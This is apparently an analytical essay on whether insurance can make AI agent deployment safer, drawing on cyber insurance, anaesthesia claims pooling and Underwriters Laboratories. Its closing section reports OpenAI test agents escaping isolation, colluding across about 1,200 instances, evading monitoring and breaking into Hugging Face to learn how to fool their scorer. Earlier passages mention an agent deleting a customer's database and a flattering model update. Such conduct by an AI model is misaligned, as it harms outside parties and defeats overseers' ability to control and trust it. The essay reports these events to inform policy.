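Insurers could observe AI agents better than car insurers could observe drivers in the 1970s. An insurer can read an agent's logs. It can also check in advance which databases the agent has permission to delete and where the backups are, just as a fuel tank insurer can check a tank's age and material. An insurer could offer a discount for an off-site backup, much as Zurich did for a double-walled tank, and could have the customer bear part of each loss.

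Some precautions, like careful driving, are hard for an insurer to observe. A company may require human approval for every large payment, but the employee who gives it may stop reading the requests after the first hundred, and the log would still show an approval for each one. An insurer that gives a discount for having an approval step could then be rewarding a control that no longer works.

The price of tank insurance also relied on a stable relationship between age and leaks. Steel corrodes over many years, so claims from old tanks help predict later leaks. An AI agent's risk can change within months, so last year's claims may describe a system that nobody uses any more, and there are few claims to begin with. Companies also have less incentive to invest in agent controls. A double-walled tank costs at most $3,000 extra and brings premium savings worth more than $5,300 over 30 years, but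 a company cannot count on an agent control earning a discount for nearly that long.

### What a study of agent insurance would need

A comparable study would need a change in insurance that companies did not choose. The new AI exclusions might provide one. If an insurer adds an exclusion when each policy renews, a customer who renews in January loses cover 11 months before one who renews in December. Renewal dates have little to do with how well companies control their agents, so researchers could compare companies that have lost cover with those that still have it. They would have to check that customers knew about the exclusion. To test risk-based pricing, an insurer could introduce it first for a random selection of customers.

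The study would also need the same accident records for both groups. Federal law required tank owners to report leaks regardless of their insurance, but insurers' claims files would miss accidents at companies that had lost coverage. Researchers should compare companies that use the same model in the same month, or they might mistake the effect of a model update for the effect of insurance.

Finding enough companies to study is a harder problem. Suppose 2% of companies have a serious agent accident each year, and insurance reduces that rate by 23%, as in Michigan. Researchers would need a year of records from nearly 13,000 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could learn something from far fewer companies by measuring precautions, such as whether companies restrict access tokens or keep backups out of an agent's reach, but they would then need separate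 evidence that those precautions prevent losses.

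## Cyber insurance and ransomware

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents. When it was new, insurers had few past claims to learn from, the technology kept changing, and nearly every customer relied on the same few software suppliers. Even so, the American government hoped insurers would make companies more secure. Researchers still disagree about how much they did.

### From breach notices to ransomware

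Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace the cyber insurance industry back to a California law, the first in the United States to require companies to report breaches of residents' personal information. California passed it after thieves took information about thousands of state employees from a state government data center in 2002. People who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it, so companies wanted insurance against the lawsuits. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute found that a breached company spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, compared with $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 on notifying people.

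The law also gave insurers some information about data breaches. Companies did not have to report most other kinds of attack, so most early policies covered only breaches.

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which security measures worked, and then to charge lower premiums to customers who adopted them. Because policies renew every year, insurers could update their requirements much faster than an agency could change a regulation.

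The market grew, but insurers failed to foresee the rise of ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays the attacker. Claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They also came to agree on some minimum conditions for cover. The best known is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Another is endpoint detection, which monitors a company's computers for malicious activity.

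Trout and colleagues blame competition for the delay. While cover was cheap and plentiful, a customer who disliked one insurer's conditions could go to another. They think reinsurers, which insure the insurers, should have insisted on minimum standards, and that multi-factor authentication might then have spread early enough to reduce the surge in claims. Reinsurers had plenty of leverage because insurers pass on about half of their cyber premiums to them.

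In 2022 the federal government stopped relying on insurers to collect the data when President Biden signed a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents. This came ten years after the meeting of experts and twenty years after California's law.

### Why AI insurance might fail in the same way

Abraham's co-author Schwarcz and Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, expect AI insurers to face the same problems that held back cyber insurers. They develop the argument further in a second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

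Insurers of AI start with few reliable records of past incidents. Companies have little reason to publicise their systems' mistakes, and if a criminal uses AI to write malware, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. Records also go out of date quickly. In cyber insurance, past attacks were a poor guide to future ones because hackers changed their methods as defences improved. Many AI accidents involve no attacker, which should make them easier to predict, but Schwarcz and Wolff think that AI changes too fast for this to help much.

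Cyber insurers mostly judged their customers by questionnaire. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication and still have old accounts without it. A proper inspection takes experts whom most insurers don't employ, and brokers and customers press for a quick, unintrusive process. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry. Under such pricing, better security doesn't lower a company's premium, just as isolating its agents didn't lower the flat premium in the earlier example.

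Fear of lawsuits made it harder to learn from the incidents that insurers did know about. Insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of an attack, and these lawyers sometimes keep details of the victim's safeguards out of the record so that nobody can use them in court. But an insurer needs to know which victims had multi-factor authentication to find out whether it prevents break-ins.

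Shared suppliers create accumulation risk. A flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could affect customers in every country and industry at once, as could a fault in a popular AI model. Cyber insurers have asked for a government backstop. Without one, many exclude certain catastrophes, such as attacks sponsored by foreign states, and limit how much cover they sell. CIR Magazine's *Insurance covers majority of cyber breach losses* reports that suppliers accounted for nearly half of data breach losses in the broker Willis's study of 5,500 claims. Not all of these suppliers would have been widely shared.

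Schwarcz and Wolff allow some exceptions. Insurers may well learn to predict self-driving car crashes, for example, because these are frequent and hard to hide. For most other AI risks, Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules set in advance are likely to change much about how companies test and protect their systems. They want governments to start early by requiring audits, tests and reports of AI harms.

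They also concede that regulators will struggle to choose the right safeguards, for many of the same reasons as insurers. This weakens the case for requiring particular defences more than the case for requiring reporting, because a regulator that requires a defence has to know that it works, and may know no more than an insurer does. Reporting rules require much less knowledge and produce data that both regulators and insurers need.

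### What insurers' conditions achieved

Early rewards for good security were small. In 2019, the cyber insurance agency Coalition offered to halve the deductible for customers that required multi-factor authentication on business email, up to a reduction of $10,000, Insurance Journal reported. The reduction applied only to losses that began with a compromised email account. A customer with a 2% yearly chance of such a loss would save at most $200 a year on average.

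Trout and colleagues report that insurers now offer discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security, including reliable backups. That would save up to $5,000 a year on a $20,000 premium. A company has a stronger reason than a discount to adopt a security measure if it cannot get cover without it. Kenneally (2025) writes in *Artificial Insurance* that the use of multi-factor authentication accelerated significantly after insurers began to require it. But she notes that, after at least ten years of trying, insurers and security experts had not agreed on how well security measures work. Insurers can therefore require a measure without knowing how much it reduces losses.

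Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses that provides the most direct evidence on losses. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured companies and by 250% across the economy. Insurers' choice of customers could explain some of the difference. If insurers turned away the worst-protected companies during those years, losses among the insured would have grown more slowly even if no company had improved its security.

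Trout and colleagues also compare insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the gap between the five best and five worst widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware hit hardest. They take this as a sign that careful insurers had fewer and smaller claims. That may be right, but a loss ratio also depends on price. An insurer that pays $6 million in claims has a ratio of 60% if it collected $10 million in premiums and 30% if it collected $20 million. With only five insurers in each group, a few very large claims could also change the result.

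Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2025* (2025) found that large companies with separate cyber policies had fewer breaches and responded to them quickly. This is a correlation, and companies that buy such policies may take security more seriously to begin with.

Evidence about particular precautions is a little easier to interpret. A study by the broker Marsh, described in Insurance Business' *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*, linked planning for an attack to fewer claims. The insurer Corvus, cited in Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurance*, found that companies with robust backups were about 2.4 times less likely to need to pay a ransom. But companies can take these precautions without buying insurance, so the findings are better evidence for the precautions than for insurance.

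Insurance can also make ransomware worse. Criminals have more reason to attack a company if they expect its insurer to pay, a problem economists call third-party moral hazard. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this problem and accept that insurance cannot replace law enforcement. It could also arise when criminals hijack AI agents, but not in an accident like the one at PocketOS.

The evidence suggests that insurers belatedly helped spread a few basic precautions, but it does not establish how much they reduced losses. Even the Geneva Association (2026), which represents insurers, calls cyber insurance a "potentially powerful, though still under-realised, governance mechanism".

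### Who pays for a cyberattack

Cyber insurance has a better record of paying for harm, at least for companies that have it. In the Willis study, insurance covered more than 95% of the average data breach loss and 90% of the average first-party loss. The Geneva Association cites a global study in which policies covered about nine out of ten losses that customers had reported as potentially covered.

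Trout and colleagues give a far lower figure, with insurance covering 28% of the loss in the average breach at an insured business. The studies probably count different costs. Willis started from insurance claims, which may leave out costs the customer never expected to recover, such as lost future business.

Most losses fall on companies with little or no insurance. Trout and colleagues estimate that insurance covers 1% to 10% of all cyber losses. Large corporations dominate the market, and only about 20% of small and medium-sized businesses have cyber cover, according to estimates reported by Cybersecurity Dive. The average ransomware claim reached $713,000 in 2025, according to the broker Aon, which could ruin a small company. If insurance for AI agents develops the same way, small businesses like PocketOS will be among the last to get it.

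### Can testing replace old claims?

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) answers Schwarcz and Wolff by pointing out that every new risk lacks a claims history and that AI systems are unusually cheap to test. Testers can attack a live AI system and see what it does, whereas nobody can safely provoke an accident at a working nuclear plant. Cyber insurers have also moved beyond yearly questionnaires, and many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly with information from cloud companies.

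Trout and colleagues turn this into a method for pricing agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure. Insurers can estimate it from similar incidents that did not involve AI and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent do as much damage as possible. They can estimate the probability of failure from tests under ordinary conditions. Exposure is the amount of work the agent does, which the model's supplier could measure. The next three terms adjust the price for the agent's design and safeguards, its industry, and the risk of many claims at once.

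Suppose an agent handles 200,000 refund requests a year, and tests suggest that one in 10,000 results in a mistaken payment, with these payments averaging $300 each. The expected loss is $6,000 a year. If the insurer multiplies this by 1.5 for a risky industry and 1.2 for accumulation risk, and wants a 10% profit margin, the premium is $12,000. Strong safeguards that earned a 25% discount would reduce it to $9,000. Unlike a premium based on revenue, this one falls if the company improves its agent.

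The method is well suited to frequent, minor errors. A company can simulate about 30,000 refund requests, for example, and if none produces a mistake, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

The risk of rare disasters is harder to measure by testing. Suppose the same agent also has a one in 100 million chance, on each request, of making an error that costs $5 million. This adds $10,000 a year to the expected loss, more than all the ordinary mistakes combined, but ruling out a risk of this size would take about 300 million tests without such an error. Red teaming may show that the error is possible, but it gives little idea of how often it would happen.

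Live monitoring could catch changes to an agent between tests. Trout and colleagues propose that model suppliers and cloud companies tell insurers which model a customer is using, which tools its agents call and whether people are approving actions as planned. This is much better than asking the customer once a year, but detailed logs could help someone sue the customer. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that lawyers have obstructed learning in cyber insurance, and adds that some lawyers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. Trout sees transparency rules and clearer liability, set through public policy, as the only real remedy.

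Testing and monitoring do not remove the risk created when many businesses depend on the same suppliers. Three companies provide the models for more than 80% of deployments, and Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at a model supplier. Under that exclusion, a company could pass every test and still be uninsured against the failure that would affect the most businesses at once.

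The replies come from people with a stake in the market. Several of Trout's co-authors on the July 2026 report also work for AIUC, and others work for insurers and brokers, including QBE, Generali and Aon. The report recommends frequent testing, yearly audits and help with fixing faults, which is similar to what AIUC sells. Its authors also include academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and not all of them endorse every claim.

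The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), Wolff writes that cyber insurers became better at advising customers as incidents increased and data improved. Regulators also became more active after an attack on a major American oil pipeline. Wolff now thinks that disclosure rules could widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price and manage. Trout and colleagues also want mandatory reporting of severe AI incidents, along with a way for insurers to pool what they know. The two sides still disagree about whether insurers will use better information to demand more from customers who can buy elsewhere.

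### Do cyber insurers' controls suit agents?

Cyber insurers may apply their existing security requirements to companies that use AI agents. Kenneally compared 11 common requirements with 15 kinds of AI threat and estimated that, on average, the requirements left about 78% of the threat unaddressed. The estimate is based on her expert judgement of what each measure can do, not on insurance claims or experiments.

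Kenneally later reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and judged whether a standard cyber control would plausibly have prevented or materially reduced the harm. She concluded that none would have in 329 of them, or about 92%, and that controls would have helped only partly in the other 28 (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*).

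The 92% figure is one expert's judgement about what would have happened, not a measure of how often these controls failed at companies that had them. The expert, Kenneally, runs DLTASKOP, a company that aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk. Many of the incidents also have nothing to do with computer security, such as a lawyer citing a case that a chatbot made up, so security controls would not be expected to prevent them.

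The share could be quite different for agents alone. If, for example, 60 of the 357 incidents involved agents taking actions, and those 60 included 20 of the 28 partly preventable incidents, standard controls would have helped in a third of the agent incidents, compared with 8% of all incidents.

The PocketOS accident shows how uneven the fit can be.

| Common cyber precaution | Purpose against ransomware | Likely effect at PocketOS |
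|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Stops an intruder with a stolen password | None, because the token worked without a second check |
| Software updates | Close known security flaws | None, because the agent exploited no flaw |
| Endpoint detection | Spots malicious activity | Probably none, because the command was valid |
| Limits on powerful accounts | Restrict what an intruder can reach | Could have prevented the deletion, if they covered the token |
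| Separate backups | Restore files without paying a ransom | Would have greatly reduced the loss |
| Incident response plan | Speeds up recovery | Might have shortened the outage |

Precautions that distinguish intruders from authorised users don't stop an AI agent from causing harm, because the agent is an authorised user. Precautions that limit the damage an authorised user can do, or make it easier to undo, work much the same whether the cause is a criminal or a confused agent.

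Kenneally recommends adapting several existing requirements, including access limits, activity logs and response plans, and adding new ones such as checks on an AI system's output and human approval of critical decisions. An insurer that wants to add these will have the same problem with questionnaires that it has when asking about multi-factor authentication. A company can truthfully answer that it requires human approval, but that answer is useless unless the insurer also finds out which actions need approval and whether the agent can get around it.

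## Shared claims data: anaesthesia, electrical safety and plans for AI agents

For about twenty years, cyber insurers mostly kept their claims records private, so each had to learn from its own losses which precautions worked. In the 1980s, by contrast, American malpractice insurers let a group of doctors read their files on anaesthesia accidents. Trout and colleagues present the result as a model for AI agents.

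### How doctors pooled the malpractice files

In the early 1980s, anaesthesiologists made up 3% of insured American physicians but accounted for 11% of the money that insurers paid for patients' injuries. Their premiums rose sharply, and in 1984 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) started the Closed Claims Project to find out what was going wrong. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999), written by the project's director, describes the work.

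Serious anaesthesia accidents are so rare that even a group of hospitals sees too few to study. Insurers' files collected these cases, along with medical records, staff statements, expert opinions and the cost of each settlement. According to *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (Ward, 1986), the idea of studying the files came from a lawyer who mentioned them to a trainee doctor. The trainee and Ward tested the idea on cases from the insurer Aetna in Washington State. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) then approached St. Paul, a national insurer, and several doctor-owned insurers. By 1999, 35 insurers had taken part. Together they covered about 14,500 of the roughly 23,000 anaesthesiologists practising in the United States.

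The project worked like this:

1. After a claim had closed, a volunteer anaesthesiologist visited the insurer and summarised the file on a standard form.
2. The project's own doctors checked the summary, including the reviewer's judgement of what caused the injury and whether the care was adequate.
3. The summary entered the database without the name of the patient, doctor, hospital, insurer or place. Nobody could match it to the original file.
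4. Researchers looked for patterns and published them.

The ASA paid for all of this, while the insurers contributed access.

### What the files revealed

Reviewers found that in 29 of the first 432 cases, a breathing tube had gone into the patient's gullet instead of the windpipe, and nobody noticed in time to prevent death or brain damage. In 18 of those 29 cases, somebody had listened to both sides of the chest, which should have caught the error.

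Two newer devices could do better. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether the tube is in the right place. In a subset of 156 cases, reviewers estimated that these monitors would have prevented 20% of the complications. Those complications accounted for $13 million of the $24 million that insurers had paid. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which probably made prevention look easier than it was.

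Pooling claims also exposed a pattern that a single insurer could easily have missed. The first 900 claims included 14 healthy young patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Six died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage, although staff had responded in the accepted way. The researchers suggested giving adrenaline earlier, and later reports from other doctors supported the suggestion.

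The ASA's standards committee considered the project's findings when it wrote rules requiring pulse oximetry during surgery and a carbon dioxide check after a doctor inserts a breathing tube. Insurers added a financial incentive. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) lists discounts of 15% to 25% in several states for doctors who followed monitoring standards, and one Louisiana insurer made pulse oximeters compulsory. In Massachusetts, the main state-controlled insurer charged $24,268 a year before July 1988. Two years later, it charged doctors who followed the standards about $13,800.

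Posner's *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (2001) compared 5,480 claims by the decade of the operation. Death and brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s. Breathing problems, which the new monitors were meant to detect, fell from 36% to 14%. Insurers paid something on 64% of the claims from the 1970s and 45% of those from the 1990s.

### How much did the project cause?

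These percentages don't show that fewer patients died. The share of claims involving death or brain damage would also fall from 56% to 32% if the number of those claims stayed at 56 while minor claims rose from 44 to 119. The project had no count of the anaesthetics the insured doctors had given, so it could not calculate a death rate. Cheney acknowledges this, and takes the fall in premiums as a sign that severe injuries did decline.

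But anaesthesiologists' premiums had begun to fall relative to other doctors' before the project could have had much effect. The Doctors' Company, a member-owned Californian insurer, had required basic monitoring since 1975. *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* (Sabella, 1987), by the company's president, shows that its anaesthesiologists paid 58% more than its average doctor in 1976 and 17% less in 1987. Claims took an average of about five years after the injury to reach the project's database, so the 1987 premium was based largely on losses from operations before 1984.

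Harvard's hospitals developed monitoring standards separately. Their insurer, CRICO, asked the heads of anaesthesia to deal with the causes of its losses and gave a committee access to its closed claims. The committee concluded that poor monitoring was the most important common problem and wrote minimum standards, published in 1986. A committee member recalls in PSQH's *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership* that the ASA followed Harvard's lead. Another insurer, MMI, studied its own anaesthesia claims as part of a programme it developed in 1985 (APSF's *Insurer Studies, Cuts Risks*). A large insurer could therefore learn the main lesson from its own claims, without a national pool.

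The evidence that the project reduced deaths is weaker than its reputation suggests. Trout and colleagues report a tenfold fall in anaesthesia deaths, from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and say the project and mutual insurers are widely regarded as a major reason. In *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (2012), Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues combined 87 studies of more than 21 million anaesthetics and found that most of the improvement came earlier.

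| Deaths per million anaesthetics | Before the 1970s | 1970s–80s | 1990s–2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia the only cause, all countries | 357 | 52 | 34 |
| Anaesthesia the only cause, developed countries | 357 | 32 | 25 |
| Anaesthesia a contributing cause, developed countries | 684 | 234 | 85 |

The last row is more compatible with the project having had an effect, since deaths to which anaesthesia contributed kept falling steeply. But the middle period includes years before and after 1984, and the figures are not specific to the United States. *Anesthesia safety* (Lagasse, 2002) reviewed studies from 1966 to 2000 and found too little evidence to conclude that anaesthesia deaths had declined, partly because researchers defined them so differently.

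Trials also don't settle whether the monitors saved lives. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review in which pulse oximetry reduced episodes of low blood oxygen by 33% to 67%. The review found no significant effect on deaths, but the trials were too small to detect one.

Claims records from Massachusetts look more dramatic. The state-controlled insurer received no claims for injuries from lack of oxygen in 1988, the first full year of its discount. But sources disagree about the earlier rate. Turpin puts it at six to eight a year, while Pierce (1989), in *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*, counts 27 major claims in the 18 months to the end of 1986. Patients also often sue long after an operation, so a fall to zero within months seems too fast for safer practice to explain fully. Pierce, who had launched the project as ASA president, gave much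 of the credit to standards and monitors but also listed better training and better practitioners, and called the causes "hotly debated".

The project probably sped up a change that was already under way. Cheney acknowledges that the ASA might have written its standards without the project's data, but says that no other substantive evidence at the time was national in scope. The 14 cardiac arrests are stronger evidence for pooling claims, because neither new equipment nor one insurer's review was likely to bring those cases together. The Anesthesia Quality Institute has overseen the programme since 2019, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists.

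### Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers can also share the cost of testing products without showing each other their claims. In 1893 an engineer, William Henry Merrill, inspected electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair, many of which were serious fire risks (UL Research Institutes' *Our History*). The following year he opened a laboratory with $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. The Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association funded it (*Underwriters Laboratories Inc*). Because these were associations of insurers, no company had to pay alone for tests that would also help its rivals.

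The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and published its first safety standard, for fire doors, in 1903. Trout and colleagues describe how UL's mark became an informal test of whether an insurer would cover electrical equipment. Retailers and wholesale buyers also came to expect the mark.

No general law makes manufacturers comply with UL standards, but the law later came to support them indirectly. The American electrical code requires certain products to be certified by an approved organisation, such as UL, and the code becomes binding where governments adopt it. Insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes the code.

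A new safety device can enter the electrical code quickly. In 1995, UL investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. UL issued a standard for the device in 1996, and the device entered the code in 1999. Government engineers estimated that such devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell by about 27% between 1996 and 2019, though other improvements may have contributed.

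A rule that refers to a UL mark also applies to people without insurance. Trout and colleagues accept that standards for AI agents would need updating far more often than traditional ones.

### Why rival insurers share too little

Suppose ten insurers each have a tenth of the market, and a $3 million study would prevent $10 million in claims. Each insurer would save $1 million, so none would pay for the study alone. If they split the cost, each would pay $300,000 and come out $700,000 ahead. But an insurer that refused to contribute would still save $1 million if the others funded the study. Economists call this free-riding, and it can stop a worthwhile study.

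Claims data poses a different problem because insurers already have it but have a reason not to share it. In a new market, the insurer with the best records can price risks that its rivals can't, and it loses this advantage by sharing its records.

The malpractice insurers had less to lose by opening their files. By 1987 about 40 doctor-owned companies insured more than half of American physicians, and many of them served a single state. The doctors who owned them were also their customers and benefited directly from safer practice and lower premiums. The insurers that shared their files also didn't have to fund the research. Insurers of AI agents are more likely to compete for the same large customers, and no profession of agent operators has offered to pay for a database.

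Trout and colleagues think AI should make insurers more willing to share data because the data ages so fast. They say the length of the tasks that agents can complete without help doubles about every four months, so a private record of last year's accidents gives an insurer little lasting advantage. But this ageing also makes a shared record less valuable. At that rate, task length would double 15 times in the five years that a malpractice claim took to reach the anaesthesia database. A useful database for agents would have to accept reports of accidents within weeks, along with reports of near misses that never lead to a claim.

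### The July 2026 plan for agents

The plan in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has eight parts. The three that depend most on cooperation between insurers are incident data, research on accumulation risk, and common standards.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to combine claims, customers' reports and public information in a single incident database with agreed categories. Each record would include the model and product version, the type of harm, the estimated loss, any known cause and the agent's logs. Logs are especially important because a failing agent may keep producing plausible but wrong work instead of crashing, so that nobody reports an incident. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme at NIST, based on one that NASA runs for aviation.

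Accumulation risk is worth studying partly because there are so few suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew the update about a week later. A faulty change to how models handle payments or deletions could stay in use just as long.

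The 80% figure is a market share, so it doesn't show how many agents would fail together. According to the plan itself, nobody systematically tracks what proportion of agents rely on the same three providers. Each provider offers several models with different weaknesses, and most developers of agent products keep a backup from a second provider. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but much less when the model keeps running and does the wrong thing, because the customer gets no signal to switch.

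Agents could also set off failures in one another, as automated trading programs have done in stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full time. They want insurers to fund an institute for this work, like the one that crash-tests cars, and they want risk modellers to estimate losses from specific disasters. Possible safeguards include "circuit breakers" that pause large groups of agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. An insurer with thousands of customers might pay for these, though an individual company has little reason to.

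On standards, the plan compares four existing documents and finds them very uneven. For example, AIUC-1 requires outside tests for false statements by a model, while the international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention the problem. The plan recommends that insurers reward any robust standard. This avoids favouring the one that the lead author's employer sells, but means that no certificate yet works as UL's mark does.

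### Could cover reach billions by 2030?

Trout and colleagues believe that, if the industry coordinates, a large company could by 2030 buy billions of dollars of affirmative cover for its agents, stacked in layers from several insurers. Limits in 2026 were in the tens of millions. To grow from $50 million to $1 billion by 2030, they would have to double about once a year.

Insurers have enough money for one such policy. Trout earlier estimated that the commercial market could provide around $20 billion for a single company. Selling many of these policies is harder. If 50 companies each held $1 billion of cover and one faulty model caused them all to claim in full, the claims would total $50 billion. According to the plan, private insurers are likely to offer virtually no cover above $50 billion.

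Billions in cover by 2030 looks possible if insurers exclude failures at model providers, as the plan advises for now. But a company with a $1 billion policy could then receive nothing after a bad update from its model supplier. To apply the exclusion, the insurer would need detailed logs to prove that the supplier's model, not the customer's own settings, caused the loss. Covering such failures would require accumulation models, which the plan says are mostly still to be built.

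The timetable is also much faster than that of cyber insurance. Major cyber insurers formed CyberAcuView, a company to pool their data, only in 2021. The worldwide cyber market is more than two decades old and collects only about $16 billion a year in premiums. Trout and colleagues reply that people can build, deploy and learn from a generation of agents in about eight months, compared with ten years for cars. This lets insurers learn quickly, but only if they are already collecting the data.

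### What exists in 2026, and what stands in the way

As of July 2026, the plan describes several partial efforts and no industry-wide claims database for agents.

| Source of incident data | What it offers | Main gap for insurers of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and nonprofit databases | Publicly reported AI incidents | Too little detail for pricing, and biased towards cases that become public |
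| Brokers' information-sharing programmes | Data from some major brokers | No common pool across insurers |
| CyberAcuView | Analysis of its members' pooled data | Insurers created it for cyber losses |
| European Union reporting rules | Serious incidents involving some AI systems | Much of the data goes only to regulators |
| Proposed American AI information-sharing centre | Security warnings for critical infrastructure | Work appears to have stalled, and most agents operate elsewhere |

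The voluntary American database was also still a proposal in September, when the CSIS paper called for one.

Trout and colleagues argue that confidentiality should be easier to manage than in cyber insurance, because a model's error rate neither helps hackers nor reveals personal information. They are right about error rates, but a log of a successful prompt injection could help the next attacker. Companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputations. The anaesthesia project avoided much of the legal risk by waiting until each case had closed, but a database of agent failures can't wait that long. Trout and colleagues expect developers not to disclose damaging near misses unless the law requires it.

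Claims data about AI agents is also harder to anonymise. The anaesthesia database could leave out every name because a misplaced breathing tube is equally dangerous in any hospital. But an insurer measuring accumulation risk has to know which model was involved, and with three dominant providers, that detail may identify the supplier. An independent body could hold the full records and give insurers only totals for each model.

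Competition law is a smaller obstacle to pooling data than insurers' own rivalry. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act lets insurers pool claims data. Agreeing on policy wording or on the minimum safeguards that customers must have is legally riskier, because competitors could use such an agreement to restrict what buyers can get. Under the plan, reinsurers, trade bodies and regulators would therefore organise these agreements. In Massachusetts in 1987, the state insurance commissioner similarly approved the agreement that gave anaesthesiologists a discount for following monitoring standards.

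## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers and had no part in the test. OpenAI is large enough to pay for such damage, so the usual worry that a company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it owes, does not apply. The case is therefore a good test of whether having to pay is enough to make a developer careful.

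### What the agents did

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company gave the agents fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack.

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The test's isolation and monitoring both failed.

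The apparent motive was to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among these 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would check how they had done it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online. The scorer did not check how answers were produced, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

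OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators could cover, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards were outside the investigation's scope. Most public information about those subjects therefore comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

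According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents also used four accounts at other online services and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

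| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover that its agents were responsible |
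| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Forlini (2026) reports the 17 July contact in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by itself.

OpenAI then locked away the research model, paused some training and moved staff to security work. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity involved if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI describes the cost of the work as "significant" but gives no figure.

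### Who paid for the damage

Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock and had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens, which left some of the work to them.

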